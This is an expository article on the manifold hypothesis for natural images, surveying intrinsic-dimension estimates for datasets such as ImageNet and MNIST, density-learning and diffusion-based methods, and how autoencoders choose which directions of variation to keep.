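# GANs and autoencoders as models of the natural image manifold, and the limits of that modelling

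## Images as points in a space of pixels

The natural image manifold is the set of all images that could pass for photographs, pictured as a thin, curved surface inside the much larger space of all possible pixel arrays. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and autoencoders are two families of neural network that learn to approximate this surface from examples. Both describe an image with a short list of learned variables instead of all its pixels. They model common kinds of image well, but do badly on rare kinds and on the gaps between kinds. Engineers have built defences for image classifiers using these models, so these weaknesses matter for security as well as picture quality.

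### Pixel space

A computer stores a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for classifiers, is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each number has its own axis, the image is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, called pixel space. Every possible image of that size is a point in this space, from a wedding portrait to television static, and two images are close together when their pixel values are nearly the same.

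Almost every point in pixel space is an image of static, as Melas-Kyriazi (2020) points out in *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning*. A small calculation shows why. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly show the same surface and have similar brightness. In a 64 × 64 grey image whose pixels are picked at random from 256 brightness levels, the chance that a pixel is within 32 levels of the one to its left is at most 65 in 256, or about a quarter. The chance that all 4,032 side-by-side pairs are this close is therefore below 1 in 10^2,400. Real photographs have larger differences at a few sharp edges, but random images have them in about three pairs out of four.

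*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) estimates that about 10^5,180 of the 10^9,860 possible greyscale arrays of 64 × 64 pixels are natural images, or one in 10^4,680. The researchers trained a network to assign probabilities to small greyscale versions of the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and converted the average log probability into a count. The estimate is only as accurate as the network's probabilities, which nobody can check against the true ones, though two networks trained on separate halves of the data gave nearly the same probability to each image.

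Photographs are learnable because they have neighbours as well as being scarce. Turning the camera by a degree or dimming the lamp a little changes one photograph into another. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates this with pictures of a car taken every five degrees around a circle. Each picture has 110,592 pixel values, yet the camera's position accounts for the differences between them. As the camera circles the car once, the image traces a closed loop through pixel space. The loop bends so much that the 20 straight directions that best fit the pictures capture only 91.5% of the variation, although a single angle generates all of it.

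Most small changes to a photograph's pixels do not produce another realistic image. Two frames from a film of a dog in a park are very close in pixel space, but *Computational Analysis of Deformable Manifolds* (2020) notes that other arrays at the same distance need not look real. Straight lines between more distant photographs also pass through unrealistic images. The midpoint of such a line is the pixel-by-pixel average of the two photographs, which looks like a double exposure. A path from a frowning face to a smiling one has to curve through pixel space if every face along it is to be believable.

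### Manifold, density and support

A *d*-dimensional manifold is a set that looks like flat *d*-dimensional space near each of its points. For example, a circle on a sheet of paper is a one-dimensional manifold, even though the paper has two dimensions, because any small piece of the circle looks like a bit of straight line. The number *d* is called the intrinsic dimension, and it is the number of independent directions in which a point can move without leaving the set.

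For a few artificial image sets, the manifold is known exactly. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) uses one of these, dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 grey pictures of a square, an ellipse and a heart. The pictures are points in a space with 4,096 axes, but pictures of any one shape vary in only four ways: size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Each shape therefore has its own four-dimensional manifold. Rotation loops back to its start, while the other three variables each have a minimum and a maximum.

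A probability density gives a value to each point of a space, and the probability of a region is the integral of the density over it. In the plane, this is roughly density times area. If a point is chosen at random on a circle of radius 1, a thin ring of width *w* around the circle has area 2π*w* and contains all the probability, so the average density inside the ring is 1/(2π*w*). This is about 1.6 for *w* = 0.1 and about 159 for *w* = 0.001, and it grows without limit as *w* approaches zero. No ordinary density can reproduce this distribution, because the circle has zero area and any function integrates to zero over a set of zero area, so the circle would get probability 0 instead of 1.

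The cure is to measure length in place of area. Along the circle the density is 1/(2π) per unit of length, and the probability of an arc is its length times that value. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give the general rule for a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ and a region $A$:

$$P(A) = \int_{A \cap \mathcal{M}} p(x)\, d\mathrm{vol}_{\mathcal{M}}(x),$$

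where the integral adds up length, area or higher-dimensional volume within the manifold only. If photographs lie exactly on a manifold, they have a density of this restricted kind and none in pixel space. A model that tries to learn a pixel-space density for them is chasing an infinite value, and Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that numerical instability is then unavoidable in high dimensions.

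The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all of its probability. For the random point on the circle, the support is the circle. Moving the point slightly in a random direction, by an amount drawn from a bell curve, expands the support to the entire plane, because a bell curve never reaches zero. Nearly all the probability still lies in a narrow ring, so the support can be a poor guide to where the data are.

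### The manifold hypothesis

In its exact form, the manifold hypothesis is the claim that real images lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The looser form asks only that they lie near one. *An approach to Fisher-Rao metric for infinite dimensional non-parametric information geometry* (2025) puts the looser form as a formula:

$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^n \setminus N_\delta(\mathcal{M})} f(x)\,dx \approx 0.$$

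Here $f$ is a density on the whole space and $N_\delta(\mathcal{M})$ is the set of points within a small distance $\delta$ of the manifold. Almost no probability lies outside that thin layer.

The looser form is more believable, if only because every camera adds some noise. Theorists still mostly work with the exact form because it makes proofs possible. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) acknowledges that real images concentrate near a manifold, but proves its results for images exactly on one. It argues that the difference stops mattering once the noise under study is much larger than the thickness of the layer around the manifold.

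The intuitive case for an image manifold rests on the two facts above, that random pixels hardly ever make a picture and that every picture has similar pictures around it. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, attribute this argument to the deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow and co-authors, and directly estimate ImageNet's intrinsic dimension at a few dozen. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives a reason to expect a low dimension, which is that physical laws constrain what the data can look like.

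Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, think the manifold hypothesis has the wrong name. Three lines that meet in a Y form a one-dimensional set, but the set is not a manifold because it does not look like a line at the junction. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold, but it is not low-dimensional in any useful sense. They think real data usually have branches and a dimension that changes from place to place. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) cites evidence that many image datasets fit a union of disconnected manifolds better than a single manifold, with roughly one per class, each possibly with its own dimension.

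The hypothesis may also be empty, because a sufficiently wiggly curve can pass through any finite collection of photographs, so no dataset could refute the bare claim. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves something stronger, that a smooth closed surface chosen to fit the data can reproduce all the distances within any finite dataset as accurately as one likes. The hypothesis has content only if it also limits how large the manifold is, how sharply it bends and how closely it approaches itself. The last two are captured by a quantity called reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the manifold has a single nearest point on it.

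The objection most relevant to image models comes from Guth and colleagues, who found that the number of free directions varies enormously from image to image. It is small around a simple object on a blank background, but can approach the full dimension of pixel space around a picture full of dense texture, over neighbourhoods of non-negligible size. So "thin" describes some parts of the image set much better than others. These objections still allow the weaker claim that photographs fill a tiny and highly structured part of pixel space, and that for many photographs most directions lead out of it.

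### Two kinds of low-density region

A region of pixel space can have low probability because real images there are rare or because there are none. *Beyond Generative Priors* (Park and Um, 2026) writes the set of rare images as $\{x \in \mathcal{M} : p(x) < \epsilon\}$, the points on the manifold whose density falls below a small threshold, and gives ostriches and stealth aircraft as examples. Static, double exposures and most points between an image of a cat and an image of a lorry are not real images, so they lie off the manifold. A model can fail by leaving out rare real images, such as ostriches, or by producing images off the manifold, such as half a cat fused to half a lorry.

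A search for unusual images can easily stray off the manifold of natural images. Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, steered an image generator towards pictures that a classifier's internal features marked as unusual for their class. Gentle steering produced unusual, convincing pictures, but strong steering produced poor ones, because a garbled picture also counts as unusual. They had to add a second signal, from a network that distinguishes real from synthetic images, to keep the results near the manifold.

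Which images count as rare depends on how rarity is measured. Park and Um used two measures to pick out the 25 rarest images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The 25 chosen by distance to the nearest other images in the set were scattered across the classes. When they used the density implicit in DINOv2, an image encoder trained on 142 million pictures, 60% of the 25 were birds and 24% were planes.

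A kind of image can be common even if its density is low. In the model of Guth and colleagues, the densities of real test photographs differ by a factor of around 10^14,000. Small objects on plain backgrounds have the highest densities and busy textures the lowest, yet busy textures appear in any photo album. The probability of seeing a kind of image is its density times the volume it fills, and there are vastly more distinct images of gravel than of a spoon on a white table.

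Guth and colleagues also found that lowering an image's contrast raises its probability, so a path through a blank grey image can connect any two photographs without crossing an empty region. This fits poorly with the idea of fully disconnected manifolds, though the direct path from a cat image to a lorry image still crosses an empty region.

### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, its latent code $z = f(x)$, and the decoder rebuilds an image $g(z)$ from the code. The space of possible codes is the latent space. Because the code has far fewer numbers than the image, the networks can rebuild images accurately only by exploiting regularities in them. The reconstruction $g(f(x))$ is generally close to $x$ when $x$ resembles the training images.

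A GAN has no encoder, so finding a latent code for a given photograph takes a separate search or an extra network. Its generator turns a random latent code into an image. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. BigGAN, a well-known example that Pope and colleagues used, turns 128 latent numbers into an image of 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 pixel values. The set of all images that a generator or decoder can produce is its range. With 128 latent numbers, the range has at most 128 dimensions, however many pixels the images have.

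Diffusion models make images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step a network estimates the clean image, and in doing so it learns the score, the gradient of log probability density, which points towards more probable images. The intermediate stages are as large as the image itself, so a basic diffusion model has no small latent space, although popular variants run the same process on an autoencoder's codes. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026), which builds on a related method, compares training a network to predict the clean image with training it to predict a noisy quantity. Both targets worked equally well with image patches of 48 numbers, but only the clean image worked with patches of 768, as one would expect if clean images lie near a thin surface and noise fills the whole space.

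### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Often the attacker starts from a correctly classified image $x$ and looks for a change $\delta$, within some small size limit, such that $x + \delta$ gets a different label but looks the same to a person. When the manifold has a few dozen dimensions and pixel space has 150,528, nearly every direction leads off the manifold, so a small change with no other restrictions will almost always be off-manifold. An attacker can also stay on the manifold and look for a real pose or lighting condition that the classifier gets wrong.

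In a security setting, an opponent chooses the input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It uses the term "evasion" for altering an input to change a system's response. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports the institute's example of lane markings meant to confuse a self-driving car. Rare errors matter more when there is an opponent. If a classifier fails on one photograph in a million, the owner of a holiday album will probably never notice, but an attacker who finds or constructs that photograph can submit it every time. Low-density regions are the natural place to look for such images, since ordinary test images rarely fall there.

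## Measuring how few dimensions image datasets have

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of the set of all photographs from samples because they can't measure it directly. Most use the distances between images. Newer methods use networks that remove noise, and tend to give much higher estimates.

Tiny patches of photographs are simple enough to map directly. In *On the local behavior of spaces of natural images*, Carlsson and colleagues (2008) studied high-contrast patches of 3 × 3 pixels. Once they removed differences in overall brightness and contrast, each patch was a point in a seven-dimensional space, and the most common patches lay close to a two-dimensional surface. One coordinate on this surface is roughly the angle of an edge or stripe, and the other runs from edges to stripes. Pope and colleagues cite this and similar patch studies as evidence of low-dimensional structure.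 Whole photographs have far too many pixels to map this way, so researchers usually estimate only the number of dimensions.

### The nearest-neighbour estimator

Doubling the radius multiplies the area of a disc by four and the volume of a ball by eight. In *d* dimensions the factor is 2^*d*. If a sample of images covers a *d*-dimensional manifold evenly, the number of images within a distance *r* of any one image grows in proportion to *r*^*d*, so the growth rate gives *d*.

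The statisticians Levina and Bickel built an estimator on this idea in 2004. Let $T_j(x)$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, and draw the ball around $x$ that just reaches the $k$-th. A neighbour somewhere inside this ball lies within a smaller radius $r$ with probability $(r/T_k)^d$. If its distance is $T$, then $\log(T_k/T)$ exceeds a value $a$ with probability $e^{-da}$. This is an exponential distribution, whose mean is $1/d$. Averaging the logarithms over the $k-1$ neighbours inside the ball therefore estimates $1/d$, and the inverse of the average estimates $d$:

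$$\hat{d} = \frac{k-1}{\log(T_k/T_1) + \log(T_k/T_2) + \cdots + \log(T_k/T_{k-1})}.$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of an image are at distances 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3. The logarithms of the ratios of the largest distance to the other two are log(1.3/1.0) = 0.262 and log(1.3/1.1) = 0.167. Their average is 0.215, so the estimated dimension is 1/0.215, or about 4.7. Neighbours at nearly equal distances give a high estimate because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

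*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) gives a version of the estimator with $k$ in the numerator instead of $k-1$. In the example, this raises the estimate from 4.7 to 7.0, so an estimate from three neighbours means little by itself. With 20 neighbours, the two versions differ by only about 5%.

Averaging the local estimates over a whole dataset removes most of the remaining noise. Pope and colleagues average the inverses of the estimates and then invert the result, a correction that MacKay and Ghahramani proposed in 2005. For two images with estimates of 2.5 and 10, the ordinary mean is 6.25. The inverses are 0.4 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.25, so the corrected estimate is 4. Without the correction, a few images whose neighbours happen to be almost equally far away would produce very large estimates and dominate the average.

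The formula does not include the number of pixels. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux placed the same five-dimensional sphere in spaces of 6 to 50 dimensions, and the average estimate from each of the eight estimators they tested stayed the same. But the formula requires neighbourhoods small enough that the manifold is nearly flat and the density nearly constant inside them, and nobody knows whether that holds for photographs.

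### Estimates for well-known datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the estimator to seven image collections, using 3, 5, 10 and 20 neighbours. Their estimates for ImageNet, which has 150,528 numbers per image, ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions. The estimates ranged from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 numbers per image, and from 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 numbers per image.

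| Dataset | Contents | 3 neighbours | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | celebrity faces | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | everyday scenes | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
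| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

The choice of *k* changes the estimates by up to a factor of three, but only CelebA changes its place in the ranking of datasets. As one would expect, digits have a lower estimated dimension than small photographs of objects, which in turn have a lower one than large photographs of scenes.

The true dimension of a set of photographs is unknown, so Pope and colleagues tested their estimates on generated images whose dimension had a known upper limit. They used BigGAN, the image generator from the previous section, which consists of continuous, piecewise linear operations that cannot raise the dimension of a set. They fixed all but 10 of its 128 latent numbers at zero and chose the other 10 at random, so the images could have at most 10 dimensions. The estimates settled around 10 for pictures of basenji dogs. They stayed below 10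 for pictures of coffee, perhaps because some of the 10 numbers barely alter those pictures.

The same test is much less reassuring about the estimator at higher dimensions. With 10,000 basenji pictures and between 3 and 25 neighbours, the estimates were 10.5 to 19.2 for 16 free latent numbers, 16 to 28 for 32, and 20 to 32 for both 64 and 128. Either the estimate stops rising with the true dimension or BigGAN makes little use of its extra latent numbers, and this experiment cannot show which.

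In another experiment, Pope and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 along a chosen number of directions, which guarantees that the dimension is at least that number. With 256 noise directions the estimates were only 20 to 28, and with 2,560 they were 136 to 197. They expected the estimates to be somewhat low, because the noise may be small compared with the ordinary variation between photographs and because there were too few images. Still, an estimator that is too low by a factor of roughly ten or more on noisy CIFAR-10 could also be far too low on ImageNet.

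### Training data and intrinsic dimension

The ranking of datasets may be sound even if the numbers are too low, and Pope and colleagues tested whether the ranking predicts anything. Theory suggests that it should, because the number of examples a learner needs to separate two classes can grow exponentially with the dimension of the manifold they lie on. The theoretical bounds on this number do not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space.

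One experiment used BigGAN to generate 32 × 32 pixel pictures of basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 latent numbers free to vary. A standard classifier, ResNet-18, was then trained to separate the two breeds on increasingly large sets of these pictures and tested on 1,700 others. The more latent numbers were free to vary, the more training pictures the classifier needed to reach a given error rate.

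Next they kept all 128 latent numbers and changed the size of the pictures, from 16 × 16 pixels to 256 × 256. This multiplied the pixel count by 256 but had little or no effect on the amount of training data needed. The test was an easy one because they enlarged the pictures by copying pixels, which adds no detail, while a photograph from a better camera has new detail as well as more pixels.

Real images showed the same pattern less clearly. Separating pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all resized to 32 × 32 pixels, generally took more training data when the dataset's estimated dimension was higher. However, some of the learning curves crossed when training sets were small, and the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was narrower than their estimates suggested. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 in more directions also increased the data needed, although noise also hides the object,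 which could itself make more data necessary. For images of printed letters, each added type of distortion, such as rotation or scaling, raised the estimated dimension and generally increased the data needed.

A classifier learns from thousands of images in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the difficulty of its task increases with the number of ways the images vary. This is better evidence for low-dimensional structure than the dimension estimates, because it holds whether ImageNet's true dimension is 40 or 400.

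### Biases of distance-based estimates

Estimates of a high dimension come out too low when there are too few images. In *d* dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2^*d* times as many images, which is about a million times for *d* = 20 and 10^30 times for *d* = 100. No dataset is large enough to fill such a space densely, so even an image's nearest neighbours are far away. A ball large enough to contain them extends around bends and past the edges of the data, so the number of images inside it no longer grows as *r*^*d*, where *r* is the ball's radius.

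Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux measured the bias on shapes of known dimension. With 500 evenly spread points, the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 4.8 for a five-dimensional sphere, 8.3 for a ten-dimensional one and 13.5 for a twenty-dimensional one. Uneven sampling generally made the underestimation worse.

Noise has the opposite effect, raising the estimate by spreading points in directions outside the manifold. In the survey's tests on a five-dimensional sphere, every estimator gave higher values as noise increased, and a larger sample did not necessarily help. A wide neighbourhood reduces the effect of noise but includes more of the manifold's curvature, while a narrow one is nearly flat but dominated by noise. Photographs have camera noise and perhaps a great many dimensions, so the two biases push the estimate in opposite directions by unknown amounts.

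The choice of estimator can matter more than either bias. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 × 64 pixels. Researchers widely believe that this set has three dimensions, two for the camera's position and one for the lighting. The estimates ran from 3.5 to 25.7, and six were below 6, including the Levina–Bickel estimate of 4.3. The two highest, 10.1 and 25.7, came from methods that fit a flat or gently curved surface to each neighbourhood and count the directions in which the points spread noticeably. These two methods had been among the best on artificial shapes. Real images spread slightly in a great many directions, and the small amounts add up.

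Pope and colleagues had found similar disagreement. With five neighbours, the Levina–Bickel estimator gave 21 for CIFAR-10, while three others gave 7, 11 and 96. One of those three also rated MNIST digits as more complex than the photographs of CIFAR-100. They preferred the Levina–Bickel estimator because only it came close to 10 on the basenji pictures. That is a reasonable basis for choosing it near 10 dimensions, but weak evidence that it can be trusted at 40.

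### Differences between kinds of image

A single dimension estimate for a whole dataset can also obscure differences between its classes. Describing the ways people write an 8 should take more numbers than describing the ways they write a 1. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) applied the nearest-neighbour estimator to each class separately in six datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN.

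To rule out chance, they drew 11 random subsets from each class, usually of 1,000 images, and repeated the estimate on each. The estimates varied much less within a class than between classes, again except in SVHN, so chance cannot explain the differences between classes. A shared bias could still distort those differences. Since the estimator underestimates high dimensions more than low ones, the true differences may well be larger.

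On CIFAR-100, classes with a higher estimated dimension also tended to be harder to classify, though the correlations were weak, between −0.24 and −0.27 for three different networks. When Brown and colleagues gave high-dimensional classes more weight in training one network, its accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 61.8%.

They also used BigGAN to test how the estimator averages over a mixed dataset. They generated 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers with all 120 of their version's latent numbers free to vary, and another 64,000 with only one free. The estimator gave 22 for the first set and 3 for the second, whose true dimension is at most 1. For the two sets together it gave 5. The estimator averages inverses, which pulls the result towards the simplest images, and the inverses of 22 and 3 average to about 1/5. By the same arithmetic, ImageNet's estimate of 26 to 43 reflects its plainer pictures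 more than its most intricate ones.

Brown and colleagues conclude that image datasets consist of several manifolds of different dimensions. They also argue that these manifolds are separate, which matters for generators. Their method gives one dimension estimate per class, so it cannot show how dimension varies within a class.

### Dimension around a single image

Guth and colleagues first learned the density of images, then used it to measure dimension around individual photographs. Their network takes a 64 × 64 greyscale image with noise of variance *t* added to each pixel, and outputs its energy, the negative logarithm of its probability density at that noise level. Diffusion models normally learn only the score, the slope of the log density. Following the slope leads to the nearest peak, but working out which of two peaks is higher requires an accurate slope all the way between them,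 where there may be no training images.

Noise provides a way around this problem. As noise increases, separate peaks blur together until they merge. Guth and colleagues therefore trained the network on two slopes at once, one with respect to the image and the other with respect to the noise level. For a clean image $x$, a noisy version $y$ and $D$ pixels, the targets are

$$\nabla_y U \approx \frac{y-x}{t}, \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial t} \approx \frac{D}{2t} - \frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2t^2}.$$

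Both are easy to compute in training because the researchers add the noise themselves. To compare two peaks, one can follow the energy from one peak up to a noise level where they merge, then back down to the other. At the highest noise level, the distribution is almost exactly a bell curve whose energy is known, which fixes the overall constant.

Two networks trained on separate sets of 10 images assigned very different densities to the same picture. Their values converged as the training sets grew and were nearly identical at 100,000 images each. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that two networks of the same design could still share the same error. But on artificial data with a known density, their method recovered the correct energies, while learning only the slope with respect to the image failed.

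The densities of the 50,000 test photographs spanned 3.44 powers of ten per pixel, which over 4,096 pixels gives the factor of about 10^14,000 mentioned earlier. Simple statistical models of images predict a much narrower range. If an image is the sum of many independent components, their random differences average out and nearly every image has about the same log density. Low-density photographs are common only because they fill far more volume, and a set of images can fill more volume by varying in more directions.

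Guth and colleagues count these directions with a quantity called effective dimension. They add noise of variance *t* to an image $x$, let the best possible denoiser estimate the original from the noisy version $y$, and divide the average squared error by *t*:

$$d_{\text{eff}}(x,t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\mathbb{E}_y\!\left[\lVert x - \hat{x}(y)\rVert^2\right].$$

Suppose that the images near $x$ form a flat *d*-dimensional surface. The denoiser can remove noise that points away from the surface, because no real image lies there, but not noise along it, because the shifted image is just as plausible as the original. This leaves a squared error of *t*, the noise variance, for each of the *d* directions, so dividing the total by *t* gives *d*. For example, noise of variance 0.01 on 4,096 pixels adds an average total squared error of 40.96. If denoising reduces this to 0.5, the effective dimension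 is 0.5/0.01 = 50.

The measured dimension depends on the amount of noise, as it should. A long paper ribbon looks two-dimensional up close, one-dimensional from across a room and like a point from far away. A tightly coiled thread can change the other way, looking like a line up close and a filled disc from further off. A photograph, too, has a dimension only at a given scale.

Every test image had an effective dimension near zero under very strong noise and close to the full 4,096 under very weak noise. For noise variances from 10^-9 to 10^-2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, different images at the same noise level had effective dimensions spanning nearly that whole range. The largest of these variances corresponds to noise of about a tenth of full brightness, which is easy to see. High-density images had low-dimensional neighbourhoods even at fairly small scales, while low-density images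 had nearly full-dimensional ones even at fairly large scales.

The results for very weak noise are less reliable. The network's density is above zero everywhere by design, so its effective dimension must rise to 4,096 as the noise gets weaker. Pixel brightness comes in steps of 1/256, and noise with a variance much below 10^-5 is smaller than these steps. Neither problem affects the range of dimensions at larger scales.

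Scale explains part of the gap between Pope and colleagues' few dozen dimensions and the thousands found here. A method based on neighbours cannot measure detail finer than the distance between neighbours, and two unrelated photographs are much further apart than a photograph and a slightly noisy copy of it. At that scale, the exact position of each blade of grass hardly affects the estimate. Sampling bias and averaging over images lower Pope and colleagues' figure further. Guth and colleagues add that their own dimensions are too high to explain how networks learn image densities from so few examples, so photographs must have some further regularity that nobody has described yet.

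### Estimates from diffusion models

Diffusion models can be used to measure dimension at fine scales without close neighbours. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues prove in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) that, as noise fades, the score near a manifold points straight towards it, because probability rises fastest in that direction. They make many copies of an image, add a little noise to each, and compute the score at each copy. Together, the scores span the directions that lead off the manifold. Subtracting the number of these directions from the number of pixel values gives the intrinsic dimension.

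This approach gives much higher estimates than neighbour distances do. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that it gives 66 dimensions for the digit 1 in MNIST and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the older nearest-neighbour figures as severe underestimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) used the same approach and got a similar result for MNIST. It also found clear differences in dimension between classes in MNIST, in a set of handwritten Japanese characters and in a set of clothing pictures.

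The new figures cast doubt on how researchers have judged estimators on real images. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux took the accepted range for the digit 1 to be 8 to 11, and by that standard one of their eight methods failed with an estimate of 84.7. If the true dimension is 66, that method was closer than the ones that landed in the accepted range. The sculpted faces are a fairer test because the expected answer comes from how the pictures were made. The diffusion figures also have a weakness, because real scores never fall exactly into a limited set of directions and someone has to decide which small components to ignore.

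An estimator called FLIPD avoids counting directions. It looks at how fast the density at an image falls as noise blurs the distribution. Picture a thin straight wire in a room, with probability spread along it. Noise of width $\sigma$ spreads this probability over a disc around the wire, so the density on the wire falls in proportion to $1/\sigma^2$. On a logarithmic scale the slope is −2, and adding the room's three dimensions gives 1, the dimension of the wire. For pixel space of dimension $D$ the rule is

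$$d(x) = D + \lim_{\sigma \to 0} \frac{\partial \log p_\sigma(x)}{\partial \log \sigma},$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density after blurring. A diffusion model's score is enough to compute the slope.

The original proof of FLIPD's rule covered only flat surfaces. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) extended it to curved manifolds and to collections of separate manifolds with different dimensions. The proof assumes a perfect score and vanishing noise, but a real network has an imperfect score and becomes unreliable when noise is very weak. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) works out how quickly the estimate approaches the true dimension as noise shrinks, and how hard the dimension is to estimate at a fixed noise level. It notes that errors in the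 trained network add to the error in the estimate.

*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) also studies data made of pieces with different dimensions. In its simulations, an estimator based on a diffusion model handled noise better than the Levina–Bickel estimator and a standard surface-fitting method, and did about as well as both on clean data. Effective dimension belongs to the same family, since Guth and colleagues show that it can be defined equivalently by how the log density changes with noise.

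### Predicting clean images

Research on image generators provides a different kind of evidence. A diffusion model can learn to predict the clean image, the noise, or a mixture of the two called a velocity. Given the noisy input, simple algebra converts any of these into the others, so the choice would hardly matter for a network with unlimited capacity. *Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) argues that it matters a great deal for real networks. If clean images lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a network with limited capacity can still represent them, whereas noise varies in every direction and takes more capacity to represent.

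The experiments testing this used transformers that split an image into square patches and process each patch as one unit. With patches 16 or 32 pixels wide, models that predicted clean images produced good results on ImageNet, while models that predicted noisy quantities could fail completely.

*One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* compares predicting clean images with predicting velocity. It measures quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On images 64 pixels wide, with 48 numbers per patch, predicting clean images scored 3.80 and predicting velocity scored 3.82. On images 256 pixels wide, with 768 numbers per patch, predicting clean images scored 9.56 and predicting velocity scored 164.89.

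The same researchers also ran the experiment on data of known dimension, placing a two-dimensional spiral in spaces of 2, 8, 16 and 512 dimensions and training a small network, 256 units wide, on each. Predicting clean points worked reasonably well in every space, but predicting velocity broke down in the larger ones. Later, with an improved training method, they generated ImageNet pictures 1,024 pixels wide using patches of 12,288 numbers, sixteen times the network's width of 768 channels. The FID was 4.58, compared with 3.53 for pictures 256 pixels wide. A network can hardly pass 12,288 independent numbers through 768 channels, so the patches must be highly compressible.

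Another explanation of these results puts more weight on the noise. *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network* (2026) points out that a network predicting noise has to reproduce it accurately in every direction, including those where clean images hardly vary. Any noise it misses stays in the final picture. The paper also cites tests in which transformers with small patches did better predicting velocity, and only those with larger patches did better predicting clean images, so the design of the network matters too. This explanation still requires clean images to vary little in many directions, but it does not require an exact manifold. A cloud of points that is long in some directions and very thin in the rest would give clean-image prediction the same advantage. The experiments also do not estimate the dimension of photographs.

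### The form of the hypothesis that survives

The strict version of the manifold hypothesis, in which all images lie on one smooth manifold with a single dimension, does not fit this evidence. Dimension differs between digits, between classes of photograph and between individual pictures, and for a single picture it changes with scale. A collection of separate manifolds, each with its own dimension, fits better, but it does not account for the variation with scale that Guth and colleagues measured.

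A looser, more local version of the manifold hypothesis is well supported. Photographs concentrate near a set that is thin in most directions around many images, though not all, and how thin it is depends on the scale of measurement. The training-data experiments and the success of clean-image prediction both support this version without relying on any particular estimate of dimension. The figure of 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet is best read as a rough lower estimate at a coarse scale, since the method underestimates dimension in nearly every known check at that size.

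A fixed number of latent variables is therefore a compromise. BigGAN's 128 may be more than enough for a picture of a spoon on a white table, but a picture of gravel varies in thousands of directions. A model with 128 latent variables can only produce a surface of at most 128 dimensions, so it has to leave out most of the fine variation in pictures like the gravel, even if each picture it produces looks convincing.

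## How autoencoders learn the directions in which images vary

A code of a few hundred numbers cannot record every way in which photographs vary, so an autoencoder keeps some kinds of variation and loses the rest. The training loss determines which. In the simplest case it is the average squared difference between an image and its reconstruction,

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - g(f(x))\rVert^2\right],$$

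where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the decoder. Leaving a direction out of the code adds an error equal to the variance of the images in that direction, so the loss is lowest when the code keeps the directions with the most variance.

### The bottleneck

A bottleneck is a code with fewer numbers than the image. Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1, their correlation is 0.95, and the code is a single number. If the code is the first pixel, the decoder's best estimate of the second is 0.95 times the first, which leaves an average squared error of 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. If the code is the sum of the two pixels, only their difference is lost, and the error is 0.05. No other linear combination of the pixels gives a smaller error.

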